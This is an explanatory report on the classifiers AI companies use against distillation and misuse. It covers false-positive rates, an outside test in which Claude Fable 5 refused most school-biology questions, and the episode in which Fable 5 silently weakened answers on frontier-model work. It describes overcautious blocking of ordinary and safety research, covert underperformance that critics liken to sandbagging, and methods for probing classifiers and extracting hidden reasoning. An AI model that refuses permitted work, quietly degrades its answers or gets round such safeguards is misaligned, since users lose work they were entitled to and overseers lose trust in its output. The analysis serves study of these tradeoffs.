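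OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a separate error code for cyber blocks, "cyber_policy". For biology and chemistry, OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes errors, warning emails, and an "identifier blocked" error for individual users whom OpenAI has blocked. OpenAI's general developer guide, *Error codes*, has no entry for distillation, but it also omits the cyber and biology blocks.

OpenAI also handles fallback differently. In April 2026, its coding tool Codex automatically sent suspicious cyber requests to the less capable GPT-5.2 and displayed a notice, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026). For its later GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI runs an extra check and may let the user retry on a faster, less capable model. After many risky requests about biology or cyber attacks, it may temporarily check everything the account sends to these models, on any subject. These account-wide checks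 mainly cause delays, whereas Anthropic's hour on the fallback model can change which model answers, but only in one conversation.

When Google's Gemini API cuts an answer short, it returns a "finish reason". In 2025 the published reasons included safety, prohibited content and "recitation", which covers text too close to existing works. Google thus distinguished stops related to copyright from those related to harm, but it had no published finish reason for distillation.

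## How many honest requests are blocked by mistake?

No one seems to have published a count of the legitimate requests that AI companies block by mistake. Anthropic has given three related percentages for Claude, but they measure different things, and only one is an error rate.

### Three percentages

Anthropic's extraction classifier, which blocks requests for Claude's hidden reasoning, wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, according to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's October 2026 announcement. Anthropic put this close to the level of its safeguards against biological weapons. The classifier is one of several new methods that together cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning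 by up to 100 times* (2026) notes that this reduction is Anthropic's own estimate. The error rate is also Anthropic's own estimate, and the press coverage doesn't explain how the company drew its sample or who decided which requests were legitimate.

The false positive rate for the competing-model limit is probably also below 0.1%. 许 reports that Anthropic resumed charging for refusals only where a classifier's false positive rate was below that level. Anthropic charges for refusals in the "frontier_llm" category.

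Anthropic gave a smaller figure when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June, estimating that its first competing-model limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the estimate from the original system card, the technical report that Anthropic publishes with a model. The estimate includes the requests that the limit was meant to catch, so it doesn't measure how many honest requests would be affected by mistake.

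The estimate also describes only the first limit, which was hidden from users and lasted a few days before Anthropic replaced it with a visible one after protests. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's explanation that a hidden safeguard could have a narrow target and "very few false positives", but a visible one has to be more robust because people can probe it. A spokesperson also told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers. The visible limit therefore probably affected more than 0.03% of traffic, at least at first.

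At launch, Anthropic said that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback to another model. In the rest, a classifier for cyber attacks, biology and chemistry, or distillation sent at least one request to Claude Opus 4.8. Many of these fallbacks were deliberate. Anthropic had set Fable 5 to hand over most biology and chemistry requests because it wanted to release the model quickly, even with safeguards that were too broad.

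| Figure | What it counts | Share of what | Mistakes only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | Wrong flags by the extraction classifier | Legitimate requests | Yes |
| About 0.03% | Everything the first competing-model limit would affect | All traffic | No |
| Less than 5% | Sessions with at least one fallback, for any reason | All sessions | No |

The same safeguard could flag one request in 1,000 and about one session in 20, because a session can contain many requests. If a classifier flags each request with probability p, independently of the others, the share of sessions with at least one flag in n requests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.1% and 50 requests in a session, that share is 4.9%, though real flags tend to cluster in the same sessions, which lowers it. The 50-fold difference in the table therefore doesn't show that one safeguard is 50 times as error-prone as another.

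### Who decides what counts as a mistake

A false positive rate also depends on who or what labels the requests. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring method in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation just after it responds. With a false positive rate of 1%, the method found 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Both detection rates treat the stronger classifier's labels as correct, so if it and Claude wrongly flagged the same conversation, the comparison would count that as a success.

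The definition matters even more for the extraction classifier. The coding agent's request for a "reasoning" field, meant for its human reviewer, fits Anthropic's description of a "reasoning_extraction" request even if the agent's owner is honest. Anthropic may therefore count the refusal as correct and leave it out of the 0.1%. This would also explain why the category has no warning about harmless work. The classifier could then recognise such requests very accurately and still block many honest developers.

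Fixed anti-distillation rules also block some honest requests, but these blocks are not classifier errors and have no false positive rate. With some newer models, when a customer sends back Claude's encrypted reasoning, the API returns an error if the customer has changed the earlier messages, instructions or tools. Distillers make such changes to extract reasoning, but Anthropic acknowledges that other developers make them too. It lets those developers choose to have the reasoning removed so that the request can succeed.

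### How many flags are right

Even an exact false positive rate would not show how many of the blocked requests came from distillers. That depends on how common distillation is. If d is the share of requests that are distillation, r the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the false positive rate, then

precision = d × r / (d × r + (1 − d) × f).

Suppose a service receives 100 million requests, and its classifier catches 90% of distillation requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate ones. The table shows the results for three illustrative shares of distillation requests. The 90% catch rate is also illustrative.

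| Share of requests that are distillation | Distillation requests flagged | Legitimate requests flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,000 | 99,990 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90,000 | 99,900 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 900,000 | 99,000 | 90% |

The same classifier wrongly blocks about 100,000 requests in each row, and an honest customer's risk of being blocked doesn't change. But a flag is much stronger evidence against an account in the bottom row than in the top one. If Anthropic restricted accounts after a single flag, more than nine in ten restrictions in the top row would result from a false flag.

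Anthropic's disclosures don't show which row is closest to reality. Anthropic attributed nearly 3 million exchanges to Alibaba on the busiest day of that campaign. If Claude handled 300 million exchanges that day, Alibaba's share was about 1%, and if it handled 3 billion, the share was about 0.1%. Alibaba wouldn't have asked for hidden reasoning in every request, so the relevant share would be lower. 许 reports that Anthropic has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers, and meaningful revenue with it, which suggests that distillation was not extremely rare.

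The share will also change over time. If the defences work and distillers move to other companies' models, Claude will receive fewer distillation requests but about as many honest ones. Precision then falls even though the classifier is no worse. Anthropic's flags might go from 90% right to mostly wrong while the published false positive rate stays below 0.1%.

### A test with 120 exam questions

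Outsiders can partly measure how often honest requests are blocked by sending harmless questions and counting the refusals. An anonymous tester did this with Fable 5 in June 2026 and published the results as *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* on the site seconds0. The questions came from MMLU, a public set of multiple-choice exam questions. The tester took the first 15 in each of eight subjects, sent each one separately through Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, and asked for only the letter of the answer.

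Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%. They blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, along with 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine. They blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120 through the same software, so the cause was almost certainly Fable 5's stricter safeguards. The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how long muscles take to restore their energy supply after hard exercise.

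The 36% is a poor estimate of how often ordinary requests are blocked, because the tester chose half of the questions from subjects near the classifier's target. The figure would presumably have been near zero if the test had covered only mathematics, and nearly 100% if it had covered only high-school biology. The tester had also expected some virology questions to be blocked. Excluding virology, 32 of 105 questions were blocked, or 30%.

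The sample is also very small, with only 15 questions per subject, and it is not random because the tester took the first 15 in each file. None of the 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics were blocked, but that would not be surprising even if the true rate were as high as 6%. The tester also warned that Anthropic could adjust the classifier at any time, and it seems to have done so quickly. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, an article in Understanding AI, reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to Opus 4.8 on the day after the launch, but got a normal answer soon afterwards.

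The high-school biology result is still hard to dismiss, because if the classifier had blocked only half of such questions, the chance of 15 blocks in a row would have been about 1 in 33,000. Some of this blocking was deliberate, since Anthropic had chosen to divert most biology requests. But the classifier blocked more school biology than virology, so it was not separating dangerous research from homework.

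None of this is evidence that anti-distillation measures block honest requests by mistake. The blocks were all in biology, chemistry and medicine, where Fable 5 had harm classifiers. The questions didn't involve building AI models, and a prompt that asks for a single letter contains nothing the extraction classifier would flag. Testing that classifier in a comparable way would require ordinary prompts that ask for explanations, worked solutions or structured output, and testing the competing-model limit would require ordinary machine learning work.

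### What users have reported

Most of the complaints that reached the press also concern harm classifiers. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes the case of Mike Famulare, who models diseases at an institute of the Gates Foundation. He reported that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of almost every session on his account, even when he typed "Hello". A greeting alone is unlikely to have set off a biology classifier, so the cause was probably something in his account or in the text that Claude Code sent with his message. The reporter asked Anthropic how often its models refused, but Anthropic did not immediately answer.

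Complaints about wrongful refusals had risen before Fable 5. Developers filed more than 30 in April 2026, up from two to seven per month previously, according to *Claude Opus 4.7 has turned into an overzealous query cop, devs complain*. They described blocks on harmless work in cybersecurity, software and science. The increase suggests that something had gotten worse, but it can't be turned into an error rate, because the number of complaints also depends on how many people use the model and how many of them report problems.

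Public complaints that name "reasoning_extraction" or "frontier_llm" are harder to find. The closest cases come from OpenAI's customers, such as the Azure user whose account Microsoft slowed over supposed distillation. OpenAI never showed whether that flag was right.

The lack of complaints is weak evidence that such mistakes are rare. During the first days of Fable 5, nobody could report that the competing-model limit had been applied by mistake, because Anthropic didn't show users when it applied. Since then, a developer whose software ignores the refusal category would not know which limit to complain about. A developer who sees "reasoning_extraction" can often fix the problem by rewording a template. If that fails, Anthropic asks the developer to send the request's ID to its support staff, so the complaint isn't public.

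### Rare overall, common in one profession

Famulare's experience and Anthropic's launch figures can both be accurate. If 95% of all sessions involve no fallback, the remaining 5% can still include nearly every session of a disease modeller. An overall rate is an average in which each group counts in proportion to its traffic:

overall rate = (group's share of requests × rate within the group) + (everyone else's share × rate among everyone else).

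If engineers who train language models sent one in every 1,000 legitimate requests, and the classifier wrongly blocked 20% of their requests and nobody else's, the overall false positive rate would be 0.02%, well below Anthropic's ceiling. Even if the classifier blocked all of these engineers' requests, the overall rate would be only 0.1%.

This may also reconcile the exam questions with Anthropic's later claim about biology. Anthropic charges for "bio" refusals, so that classifier's false positive rate should have been below 0.1% by September, three months after Fable 5 refused 15 out of 15 school biology questions. Anthropic has probably improved the classifier since June. But if it calculates the rate over all legitimate traffic, most of which is unrelated to biology, the rate for biologists could still be much higher than 0.1%.

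The original competing-model limit shows how strong this effect can be. Anthropic expected the affected 0.03% of traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the passage that thezvi quotes. If all of it came from 0.1% of organisations and each sent an average amount of traffic, the limit would have affected 30% of their requests. If they sent ten times the average, which is plausible for AI developers, it would have affected 3%, still 100 times the overall rate. Some of these organisations would have been the intended targets, and Anthropic gave no estimate of how many were not.

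Academic and safety researchers are the most likely to be caught by mistake. The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the limit targets work such as building pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), building systems for training across many computers, and designing chips. It says the vast majority of AI research should be unaffected. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* objects that the border between frontier development and other AI research, including much safety research, is extremely blurry. For instance, a university group that trains a small model from scratch to study how it learns also needs a pretraining pipeline. The system card says Anthropic put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner, and would work on precision afterwards.

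The extraction classifier's mistakes can fall mostly on a single company. An application usually sends the same instructions with every request, so if those instructions trigger the classifier once, they will probably trigger it again. The company could have most of its requests blocked while thousands of others have none blocked. Repeated flags could also make it look more suspicious. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic sets stricter usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning, and instructions that trigger the classifier 500 times in a night could look like 500 attempts.

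## What happened when Claude Fable 5 weakened answers without saying so?

Anthropic's competing-model limit was hidden at first. When the company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the model gave deliberately weaker answers to some requests about building frontier models (the most capable ones), and Anthropic did not tell users. Researchers protested within hours. Late the next day, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limit visible.

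### Launch day

In its launch post, Anthropic listed three subjects that Fable 5's new classifiers covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Flagged requests would go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened. The post didn't mention any limit on help with building frontier models. The API guide that Bricken and colleagues published the same day had no refusal category for such requests either.

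Anthropic disclosed the fourth limit only in the system card, on page 13 of 319. It has since rewritten the passage, but Willison (2026) copied the original onto his blog. In the original, Anthropic described "interventions that limit Claude's effectiveness for requests targeting frontier LLM [large language model] development". Its examples, which the current version keeps, were pretraining pipelines, systems for training across many computers, and chip design. It added that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not hand the request to another model.

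Anthropic gave three examples of how it might weaken an answer. It could modify the prompt, for instance by adding an instruction that the user never sees. It could steer the text in a chosen direction by adding a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations as it writes. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of extra weights that a provider can switch on for flagged requests. With all three methods, the answer still comes from Fable 5, so users could not have detected the weakening by checking the model's name in the response.

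Anthropic has not said which methods it used or how much worse the answers became. In the revised system card, Anthropic confirms that the first version of the measure changed Claude's capabilities while it ran. It also says that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, and reports that the version it launched didn't increase signs of distress in the model.

Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies", and *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* mentions the possibility of a subtle bug in the user's code. Both descriptions were guesses about what a weakened answer would look like. Anthropic never mentioned planting errors and had written that Claude would still respond helpfully. Nobody seems to have published a confirmed example of a weakened answer, but neither the app nor the API marked such answers, so we can infer little from the lack of examples.

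### Two limits that the press confused

Fable 5's distillation safeguard was visible from the first day, but some press reports wrongly described the hidden measure as a defence against distillation. WinBuzzer (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic had apologised for altering answers to suspected distillation requests.

| | Suspected distillation | Help with building frontier models |
|---|---|---|
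| What the classifier looks for | Attempts to collect Claude's outputs or reasoning as training data | Work on training systems, pretraining pipelines or AI chips |
| What happened at launch | Visible switch to Opus 4.8 | Weaker answer from Fable 5, without notice |
| What Anthropic announced on 10 June | No change | Visible switch to Opus 4.8, or a refusal with a reason on the API |

The two limits would catch different people, although Anthropic's terms forbid both distilling Claude and using it to develop competing models. A distiller could collect training data by asking Claude 100,000 school maths questions without ever asking how to build a model, while an engineer who asks why a training run keeps crashing may never train anything on Claude's answers.

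Other reports identified the right limit but described the wrong mechanism. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrote that Fable 5 would silently default to a less capable model. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes the mechanism similarly. A switch to Opus 4.8 would have been easier to detect, because it is a separate model with its own style and known scores.

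The episode shows that Anthropic was willing to use silent degradation (giving users worse answers without telling them) to enforce a limit based partly on its commercial terms. It is not evidence that Anthropic did so to disrupt distillation.

### The protest

Many critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Dean Ball, who had advised the White House on AI policy, wrote that "Degrading performance on ML research *without telling the user* is shockingly hostile". He said it could damage his own work and might interest antitrust authorities. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a second post in which Ball said the policy strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Ball was describing a loss of credibility, since people have more reason to doubt a company's other safeguards if it calls a commercial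 restriction a safeguard.

Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, told his followers that losing access "in an under the table fashion is appalling". In the Interconnects article *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic could filter cybersecurity and biology requests because it did so openly. But he called a model "categorically misaligned" if it makes itself less intelligent without telling the user. He also asked why Anthropic didn't use a classifier to downgrade AI research requests, as it did for the other subjects. Anthropic adopted essentially that design a day later.

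Will Brown, research lead at the AI company Prime Intellect, was more concerned with the limit itself. He said Anthropic seemed to be "starting to pull the ladder up behind them", WinBuzzer reported. On this view, Anthropic used its models to get ahead and then denied the same help to those behind it, which making the limit visible would not change. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that the limit would also slow people who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

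Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, used Anthropic's own safety argument to criticize it. The company had said it feared speeding up AI development, yet it allowed itself to use its best model for frontier research while weakening the model for others. "This means the AI frontier advances, & power imbalance increases", he wrote. The system card supports his first point, since Anthropic reports there that its staff used Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, extensively in their daily work.

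Howard proposed the reverse rule, under which the company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, but everyone else could use it that way. He said, "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance." That doesn't follow, because a rival could use the best model to build a better one. His rule would probably narrow the gap between companies, but it might not slow the field at all.

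Anthropic had already partly answered Howard in an essay published on 4 June. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from the option to slow or pause frontier development, but that it wouldn't pause alone because the least cautious developers might catch up. The same reasoning could justify limiting rivals while continuing its own research. But that holds only if Anthropic is more careful than the companies it restricts, and those companies have no reason to take its word for that.

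### The apology and the new limit

Understanding AI reports that Anthropic announced the change late on Wednesday 10 June. The company said "We made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised for "not getting the balance right". Flagged requests would now switch visibly to Opus 4.8, and the API would give a reason for each refusal. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the visible version.

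Anthropic kept the limit itself. It told Quiroz-Gutierrez that its terms already prohibited using Claude to create competing systems, and it added a national security reason that was not in the original passage. Its spokesperson said that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that the safeguards stop Claude from eroding that lead, for example by optimising chips that foreign adversaries develop.

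National security explains some parts of the limit better than others. Helping an adversary design a chip could plausibly weaken an American advantage, but Anthropic described its classifiers by subject, not nationality. An American university designing an experimental AI chip falls under the same description as a Chinese manufacturer. If national security were the main purpose, Anthropic could exempt customers whose identity and location it had verified.

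The system card contains another argument for the limit. In its risk assessment, Anthropic considers whether a misaligned Claude, one with harmful aims of its own, might undermine research at other AI companies. Anthropic counts the limit as a protection because rivals have less reason to use Fable 5 for important research if it won't help them much. This is a real safety consideration, although Anthropic rates the risk as very low.

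On 11 June, Anthropic replaced the passage in the system card. The new text describes the visible switch and omits the earlier estimate that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, without giving a new one. Researchers had little time to test the new version, because on 12 June Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all customers after the US government restricted foreign nationals' access. The government was reportedly responding to a jailbreak that drew out cyberattack skills, so the suspension was unrelated to the competing-model limit. Anthropic later restored access.

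### The case for secrecy

A visible block shows an attacker which wordings the classifier stops, which helps them choose the next attempt. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* cites work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, in which an automated method used this kind of feedback to get past Anthropic's classifiers. A weakened answer is much less useful as feedback because the attacker has to work out whether a safeguard weakened the answer or the model can't do better.

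Anthropic said it hid the limit because of the risk of probing, and that a visible safeguard would have taken longer to get right (Willison, 2026). A classifier that blocks only the most obvious requests wrongly blocks few, but an attacker who can see its decisions will soon learn to phrase requests less obviously. To catch the rephrased requests, the company has to block more requests near the boundary, many of which come from honest users.

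The argument is weakest for the well-funded rivals that Anthropic most wanted to stop. An AI company can run the code it receives, measure how fast its model trains, and compare Fable 5's advice with that of its own engineers and other models. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* predicted that Chinese developers would recognise the weakened answers within hours. Another doubted this, because the developers would never have seen the full-strength version. That objection is reasonable, but a large company could still make comparisons more easily than a doctoral student could. Anthropic had also disclosed in the system card that the hidden limit existed.

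The essay also argues that if secrecy makes a safeguard harder to defeat, one might expect Anthropic to have used it first against cyberattacks, where the possible harm is greater. Anthropic hasn't explained why it didn't. Perhaps it recognised that if Claude deliberately did a poor job of checking a company's software for flaws, the engineer who requested the check might leave the software open to attack. But poor advice about a training system also harms an engineer who relies on it.

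### The case against it

Users can't report a mistake they can't see. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that complaints about earlier classifiers helped Anthropic make them more accurate, and that a silent limit would have ended this feedback. Anthropic could also have widened the limit over time, and outsiders would at most have noticed that the model seemed worse on some tasks.

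Users also have reason to doubt answers that the limit never affected. Suppose an engineer sends 1,000 requests about machine learning and Anthropic weakens 30 of the answers. If 20% of the 970 ordinary answers and 60% of the 30 weakened answers are poor, the engineer receives 194 poor ordinary answers and 18 poor weakened ones. The limit affected only about 8% of these 212 poor answers, but the engineer can't tell which ones and so has reason to suspect them all.

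A visible limit removes most of this doubt, even when it is applied by mistake. Another commenter on the essay described being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking possibly incorrect mathematics in a machine learning paper. The quality of the work stayed high, and the commenter wouldn't have noticed the switch without the message. After the reversal, Lambert wrote in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that he could now try Fable 5 on his work and know whether Anthropic was restricting him. He still disliked the restriction, but said the secrecy had damaged his trust in Anthropic more.

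### What silent weakening does to a benchmark

Benchmarks are especially vulnerable because a tester usually assumes that every answer shows the model's best effort. Suppose Fable 5 would answer 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly, but the provider silently weakens its answers to 10% of them, and accuracy on those falls to 40%. The new score is

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%.

If weakened answers lowered Fable 5's score from 80% to 76%, readers would blame the model. A rival that scored 78% would appear to be ahead of Fable 5 when it was really behind. The tester would probably not suspect anything either. On a benchmark with 500 questions, chance can easily move a score of 80% by three points in either direction, so a four-point drop looks much like bad luck.

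A benchmark score falls by the share of questions affected multiplied by the loss of accuracy on those questions. If the share on a general benchmark matched Anthropic's estimate for all traffic, the score would fall by only about 0.01 points. But a benchmark about building language models might have 60% of its questions affected, which would lower its score from 80% to 56%. The hidden limit would therefore have had the largest effect on tests of whether AI can speed up AI research.

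Those tests matter for safety because governments and researchers use them to judge how close models are to automating their own development. A silently weakened model would seem further from that than it was. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, tested an early version of Mythos 5 by arrangement with Anthropic, but a university group without such an arrangement could test only the public model.

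Silent weakening could also mislead researchers who study sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. These researchers look for tasks on which a model does worse than its other results would predict. In June, Fable 5 might have shown this pattern on AI research tasks. A researcher could have concluded that the model was hiding its abilities when Anthropic had in fact reduced them.

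Anthropic's own results show how much a visible limit helps readers interpret a score. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Anthropic explained that Fable 5's safeguards had interrupted 20.9% of its attempts, which Opus 4.8 then finished. If both models did equally well on the remaining attempts, the safeguards lowered the score on the interrupted ones by about 18 points. Chance may account for part of the gap, because each score came from only 445 attempts. If Anthropic hadn't disclosed the interruptions, readers would probably have concluded that Fable 5 was a worse programmer.

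A tester can now use the same method. The API response includes the name of the model that answered, so the tester can report the overall score, the share of questions that went to Opus 4.8, and the score on the questions Fable 5 answered. In the example above, these would be 76%, 10% and 80%. The last figure leaves out the flagged questions, which may be unusually hard, so it doesn't measure how well Fable 5 would have done on the whole benchmark.

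### Safety researchers build models too

Much research on AI safety involves the kind of engineering that the limit targets. Alignment researchers, who try to make models behave as intended, may train a model with a deliberate flaw to see whether a new method can remove it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study what a model computes internally, often train additional networks on billions of its activations, which takes many chips. An evaluation team may ask a model to speed up a training run to test whether it can. A classifier that reads only the code may be unable to distinguish this work from commercial development.

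*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* has the most direct evidence of an effect. In the day after the launch, its writer talked to many friends who do safety research. Almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the hidden limit, so they were very hesitant to use Fable 5. The essay cites a public post by Nick Cammarata, an interpretability researcher, as an example. These accounts show that the secrecy discouraged some researchers, but not that Anthropic weakened any of their answers. There seems to be no confirmed case of an alignment, interpretability or evaluation team losing work to the limit.

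Anthropic had tested for a related problem, the refusal of safety research, by sending its models single requests for help with code that had a clear safety purpose. Mythos 5 refused less often than any earlier model that Anthropic had tested, and Fable 5 refused only slightly more often than Mythos 5. This is good evidence that the models don't reject safety research because of how it sounds. It is much weaker evidence about the competing-model limit, because a real project may run for hours and its files may never mention safety. The test also counted only refusals, so an answer weakened by the hidden limit would have passed. Anthropic's list of changes to the system card doesn't mention rerunning the test after the limit became visible.

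Reports of visible blocks on researchers are anecdotal. One of Lambert's readers said the classifier had flagged a question about why few people had followed up a 2012 paper on reinforcement learning. Another, who works on language models of genomes, had decided not to try Fable 5. That researcher might have triggered the biology classifier instead, so it can be hard for people in overlapping fields to know which limit affects them.

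Switching to Opus 4.8 makes little difference on easy work but can give much worse results on hard work. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to speed up the training of a small language model as much as possible. Mythos 5 made it about 70 times as fast on average, compared with about 33 times for Opus 4.8. Some of this gap reflects effort, since Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one more round of improvements and the older Opus 4.7 reached about 51 times. But an interpretability team with a fixed computing budget would notice the difference, because slower training means fewer experiments.

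### Access for outside researchers

Anthropic's launch plans exempted some of the people its safeguards would obstruct. Selected cybersecurity organisations could use Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards, and a small number of biologists would get a version without the biology safeguards. Anthropic announced no similar programme for AI researchers, though it knew the competing-model limit might restrict some of them.

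Lambert argued that Anthropic should have created a programme to give verified researchers unrestricted access before the launch. He wrote that Anthropic had no reason to deny access to academics and people at nonprofits, and that it could verify its customers' identities. Such a programme would probably help established universities and safety organisations most. It would do less for independent researchers, who may have no institution to vouch for them. Anthropic would also have to watch for abuse, because fraudsters had already used its educational accounts and security research programmes to get access. A company that decides which outsiders may study its model without restrictions could also favour those unlikely to criticise it.

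In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith. Such a promise would help a red team whose prompts resemble a distiller's. It wouldn't have protected testers from Fable 5's hidden limit, because Anthropic could weaken their answers without suing them or suspending their accounts. To cover that case, a company would also have to promise not to weaken testers' answers without telling them.

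## What does hiding a model's reasoning cost honest users?

OpenAI began hiding its models' reasoning in September 2024 with o1, its first model that wrote a long reasoning trace before answering. Users saw only a summary. In the launch post, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, OpenAI said it wanted to monitor the trace, for example for signs that the model was manipulating a user. It thought monitoring would work only if the model could reason freely, so it wouldn't train the trace to follow its policies. It didn't want to show users the unfiltered trace that resulted. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage.

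The monitoring argument is serious. If customers could read every trace, OpenAI would have a reason to train the model to write traces that look good, and the model might then leave out what a monitor most needs to see. OpenAI also cited competitive advantage, which Simon Willison took at the time to mean that it didn't want other companies to train on its models' reasoning. OpenAI didn't say how much each reason counted.

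Within days, OpenAI emailed warnings to some users who had asked o1 about its reasoning. According to Benj Edwards of Ars Technica, the emails said that their requests broke a policy against getting around safeguards and that they could lose access to the model. Some users reported being warned merely for mentioning a "reasoning trace". One recipient, Marco Figueroa, who managed Mozilla's programme of rewards for finding flaws in AI systems, complained that the warnings hindered his safety testing. These are users' own accounts, and OpenAI never published how many people it warned or how many of them it suspected of copying.

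### What a student learns from the full trace

A summary of the teacher's reasoning may be as short as "tested several explanations and found a memory error". The full trace contains the tests themselves, including the ones that failed and how the teacher detected the failures. Training rewards the student for predicting each token, so the student can learn those steps only if they are in the text.

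In Anthropic's test with Claude Opus 4.8 as the teacher, a student trained on the model's full reasoning solved 80.4% of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries solved 71.8%. The gap of 43 problems is too large for the choice of questions to explain, though another training run could give a somewhat different result.

OpenAI ran a similar comparison for cyber skills, published on 20 November 2026 in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. The fullest account of the design is in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). The teacher was an "Astra-class" model working on programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained one copy of a student model on the summaries that users see and another copy on the exact traces. It then gave both a light round of reinforcement learning and tested them on two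 cyber benchmarks. One of these, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in software such as browsers.

| Test | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (Anthropic) | 71.8% | 80.4% |
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
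| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6% | 38.4% |
| ExploitBench, after, with a small reasoning budget | 18.0% | 13.6% |

In the first four cyber rows, the students could use about 520,000 tokens of reasoning, the largest budget OpenAI tried. In the last row they had about 16,000, and the student trained on summaries did better. Perhaps the student trained on full traces had learned to reason at length and used up its tokens before it finished. The advantage of the full trace therefore depends on how much computing power the distiller has to run the student.

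Reinforcement learning also made more difference than access to the full trace. The student trained only on summaries scored 30.6% on SEC-bench Pro after reinforcement learning, more than twice what the full-trace student scored without it. A distiller who has summaries and can run their own reinforcement learning can still get much of the skill, so hiding the trace makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it.

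OpenAI concludes from the experiment that large numbers of full traces could pass on skills that go beyond the original tasks. The teacher's tasks were permitted, defensive work, but the students also improved at attacking software. The conclusion is reasonable, though it rests on one student model and one training procedure. OpenAI says it will test others.

### How the trace stays hidden

The simplest protection is to show a summary of the reasoning. Anthropic returned the full reasoning of Claude Sonnet 3.7 but switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models. A separate model writes the summaries and keeps the key ideas, according to a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Extended thinking*. In the rare cases where customers needed the full text, they could contact the sales team.

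A summary offers little protection if the user can ask the model to write its reasoning into the answer. Anthropic therefore uses an extraction classifier, which since October has worked in two stages, presumably much like its newer harm classifiers. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* that Anthropic calls this protection about as robust as the one that stops Claude from helping with biological weapons.

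OpenAI first trains the model to decline attempts to extract its reasoning, using past successful attacks as examples, while still answering ordinary requests for an explanation. One classifier then checks the input for such attempts, and another checks the output for leaked reasoning.

The output check also covers tool calls. When an agent calls a tool, for instance to run a script, the customer's software receives the text the agent sends, which can contain reasoning even if the final answer doesn't. In the LessWrong post *Did I catch Claude cheating*, a user describes finding a six-line comment at the top of a Python script that Claude had submitted. The comment included phrases such as "Actually, looking at the JSON...", much like Claude's reasoning elsewhere. But programmers also use comments to explain their choices, and a scan that can't tell those comments from a model's reasoning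 would block useful code.

Another protection covers reasoning that the customer already holds. When Claude works through a task in several turns, the API returns each piece of reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block". The customer can't read the block but sends it back with the next request so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning. Distillers found that they could get Claude to reveal a block's contents by editing the conversation around it. According to Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking*, the API therefore now checks for such edits and returns an error or, if the developer prefers, drops the affected blocks.

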